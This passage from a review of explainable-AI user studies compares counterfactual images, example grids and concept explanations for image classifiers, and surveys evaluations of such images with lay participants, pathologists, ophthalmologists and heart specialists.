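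The second group saw counterfactuals. Each row showed one animal changing gradually as the classifier's score moved from one class to the other. The team made these pictures with an invertible neural network, whose calculations can also run backwards. The network turns an image into a list of features z and computes the score w·z + b. Adding αw to the features raises the score by α‖w‖², and running the network backwards turns the new features into a picture. The classifier therefore generates the pictures itself, which avoids the reconstruction errors a separate generator would introduce.

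The third group saw concept explanations, which highlighted the parts of images that matched patterns inside the network. The team predicted that counterfactuals would do better than the grid and that concept explanations would do worse, because when an animal was highlighted, the matching pattern could be its colour, its shape or both.

The team analysed data from 192 participants, after removing people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

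| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Grid (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Participants who were shown concepts did far worse than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and in every image, so they dismissed attributes that the classifier used.

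The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant (p = 0.44), because large gains and a large loss nearly cancelled out. Counterfactuals raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for leg position and 23 points for colour, and lowered it by 17 points for background. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. The team had not preregistered these comparisons of single attributes, which therefore deserve somewhat less weight than the overall result.

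The exclusions may have made counterfactuals look more helpful than they are. The team removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals, but 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If counterfactuals confused more people, and the most confused were removed, those who remained would perform better than ordinary users.

#### Faint changes in the background

The team read the written answers to find out why counterfactuals misled people about the background. In the counterfactual group, 29 people saw no change in the background and correctly called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, of whom 12 concluded that the background mattered and nine decided that the change was too slight to matter.

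The background had changed, but much less than the other attributes. The team measured this with an observer network, a separate network that estimates an animal's attributes from its picture. They trained it on a version of the images without the biases in colour and block shape, and its estimates were almost exact. They then ran it on the counterfactual pictures and recorded how far each attribute changed along a row. Leg position changed by 0.662, block shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and the background by 0.045.

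Changing the background a tenth as much as the colour therefore misled about a fifth of the group. The network had no separate generator that could have caused the background change, and most image generators probably change irrelevant details more than this. Measuring the unwanted changes before showing the pictures to anyone would help, though for photographs this requires an observer network that recognises every attribute that might change.

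The size of a visible change can also be a poor guide to how much an attribute influences the classifier. Block shape changed more than colour in the counterfactuals, although the classifier relied more on colour. A participant who ranked attributes by how much they changed would have put these two in the wrong order. Participants judged only whether each attribute was relevant, so the study didn't detect this problem.

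The scoring is open to question because changing the background did flip the classifier's output for a few images, though in no consistent direction. Someone who called the background relevant was wrong about the classifier's general tendencies but could have been right about a particular image. The study tested whether people could generalise from a set of counterfactuals, and a good explanation of one decision might not help them do that.

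Sixt and colleagues think that a method that does poorly on these abstract animals would probably also struggle with photographs in which attributes overlap. It is less certain that a method that does well on the animals would also do well on photographs, since photographs have more attributes and viewers already have expectations about which ones matter. The team estimates that comparing one new explanation with the grid in this way would cost about £1,400, a small sum compared with the effort of developing a generator.

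### What people draw when asked for a counterfactual

Delaney and colleagues objected that most studies treat people as passive recipients of a program's output. They instead gave people a drawing tool and an image that a classifier had mislabelled. In a typical task, they told the participant that the classifier had labelled a 5 as a 3, and asked them to edit the image to help the classifier label it correctly.

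In the main experiment, 42 computer science students each edited 50 handwritten digits. Half of them were also told to make the smallest possible changes. They changed less than the others, but still significantly more than the algorithms that searched for small changes. In a pilot with five people and 30 doodles, participants added rotor blades to a helicopter that the classifier had labelled "mushroom". One algorithm produced no image, and the others changed a few pixels almost invisibly.

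The classifier's confidence in the intended class was also higher for the human edits. The team measured this by running the classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and averaging the results. For digits, the average was 0.94 for the human edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the four algorithms. For doodles, it was 0.71 compared with 0.16 to 0.34. But on one measure of how well an image fits in with real examples, two of the algorithms did better than people on both kinds of image.

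The experiments show only what edits people produce, which may differ from those they would rather receive or learn most from, although Delaney and colleagues treat the edits as evidence of what people prefer. Participants were asked to correct an error, and the natural way to do that is to make a badly written 5 look more like a 5. They might edit a clear 5 differently if asked why a classifier had not called it a 3. The team also averaged everyone's edits to each image before comparing them with the algorithms' output, which may have made the human versions look more typical than the individual drawings did.

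A larger study, reviewed by Delaney and colleagues, suggests that contrasts do not always help. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw common objects for a classifier to recognise. When it failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw drawings from the intended class rated their understanding of the system higher, but people who saw similar drawings from other classes did not. The similar drawings were made by other people rather than edited from the participant's own, so they probably differed from it in too many ways to isolate what had mattered.

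### Closest or more plausible

The human edits suggest that an explanation should look like a convincing member of the target class, even if that requires a larger change. An experiment on learning seems to suggest the opposite. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) compared the closest counterfactuals with "computationally plausible" ones, which had to come from the training data. They expected the plausible ones to teach people more.

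Participants played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. A good combination made the pack grow and a bad one made it shrink. Growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal also included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The other two plants had no effect. After every second round, the game showed the player a counterfactual, which was a meal that would have produced a better result.

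The team recruited 100 people and analysed 74, after removing those who seemed inattentive. Over the 12 rounds, the 40 players given the closest counterfactuals grew their packs faster than the 34 given plausible ones. The difference became significant only in the last two rounds, and the groups' averages over the whole game did not differ significantly. The two groups found the explanations equally useful.

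The group that played better was no better at identifying the rule. When asked which of the five plants mattered, the closest group classified an average of 2.9 correctly and the plausible group 3.2, but the difference was not significant. Guessing would have given 2.5, and only the plausible group did significantly better than that. Players with closest counterfactuals may have improved by following the suggested changes without working out which plants mattered. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the plausible meals differed more from what players had chosen and were therefore harder to take in.

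This is weak evidence for using the closest image as an explanation. Every change in the game was a whole number of plant leaves, so players could see even the smallest change. But the closest image that changes an ordinary image classifier's decision usually looks identical to the original. Plausibility also meant little to the players because they knew nothing about what aliens eat, whereas people know a great deal about what cats and faces look like.

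The result may still apply when a search allows only visible, realistic changes. Among such images, one that changes only the pupils could well teach people more than one that also changes the fur. How far the pupils should change is a separate question. GANterfactual exaggerates the change in its images until the classifier assigns the other class with high confidence. Mertes and colleagues think this helps lay people notice the change, but that experts might prefer an image closer to the decision boundary. None of these experiments compared small and large versions of the same visible change in a photograph.

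### Tests with medical experts

Studies with doctors have mostly tested whether the images look right. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from sets of three retinal images. They succeeded 36% of the time with images from a new diffusion method, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With images from an older method, the ophthalmologists succeeded about 90% of the time.

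In a second test, five ophthalmologists decided which retinas showed diabetic disease that needed a referral. They agreed with the intended label for 81% of real photographs and 78% of counterfactual ones, so the added or removed signs of disease made sense to them. However, the test included only counterfactuals that more than five people had taken for real in the first test, so the result may not hold for typical counterfactuals.

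Neither test measured what the doctors learned about the classifier. If the classifier had relied on the colour cast of a particular camera, a faithful counterfactual would have changed the colour and left the signs of disease unchanged. The test would then have counted the doctors' grade as incorrect, and the image would have failed even though it revealed a serious fault in the classifier.

The pathology study by Žigutytė and colleagues came closer to testing understanding. Besides judging realism, three pathologists looked at series of images in which a piece of tissue gradually changed class, and ticked the features they could see at each end on a prepared list. They reviewed 52 series for the classifier of microsatellite instability in bowel tumours. As the images moved towards high instability, orderly glands disappeared, while solid growth and mucus became more common, changes pathologists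 already associate with the condition.

Having pathologists describe the change using a fixed list tests whether experts can name it. It can also expose a mismatch between the classifier and medical knowledge. For example, some images that the lung cancer classifier labeled as adenocarcinoma kept features of squamous cell carcinoma, so the classifier may rely more on other features. But the pathologists couldn't record a change that wasn't on the list, and they didn't have to predict the classifier's output for new tissue.

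Experts can also use counterfactuals to test their own hypotheses. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that replaces named parts of a heart scan, such as the muscle of the left ventricle, with the same parts from other patients. A doctor who expects high blood pressure to thicken that muscle can check whether a thinner one lowers the classifier's prediction. Two medical experts tried the tool and found it helpful for comparing the influence of different parts and checking the classifier against known medical facts. They also worried that the combined scans might be physically implausible, because the parts of a heart depend on each other. With only two experts, the study is better at identifying such concerns than at measuring how much doctors learn.
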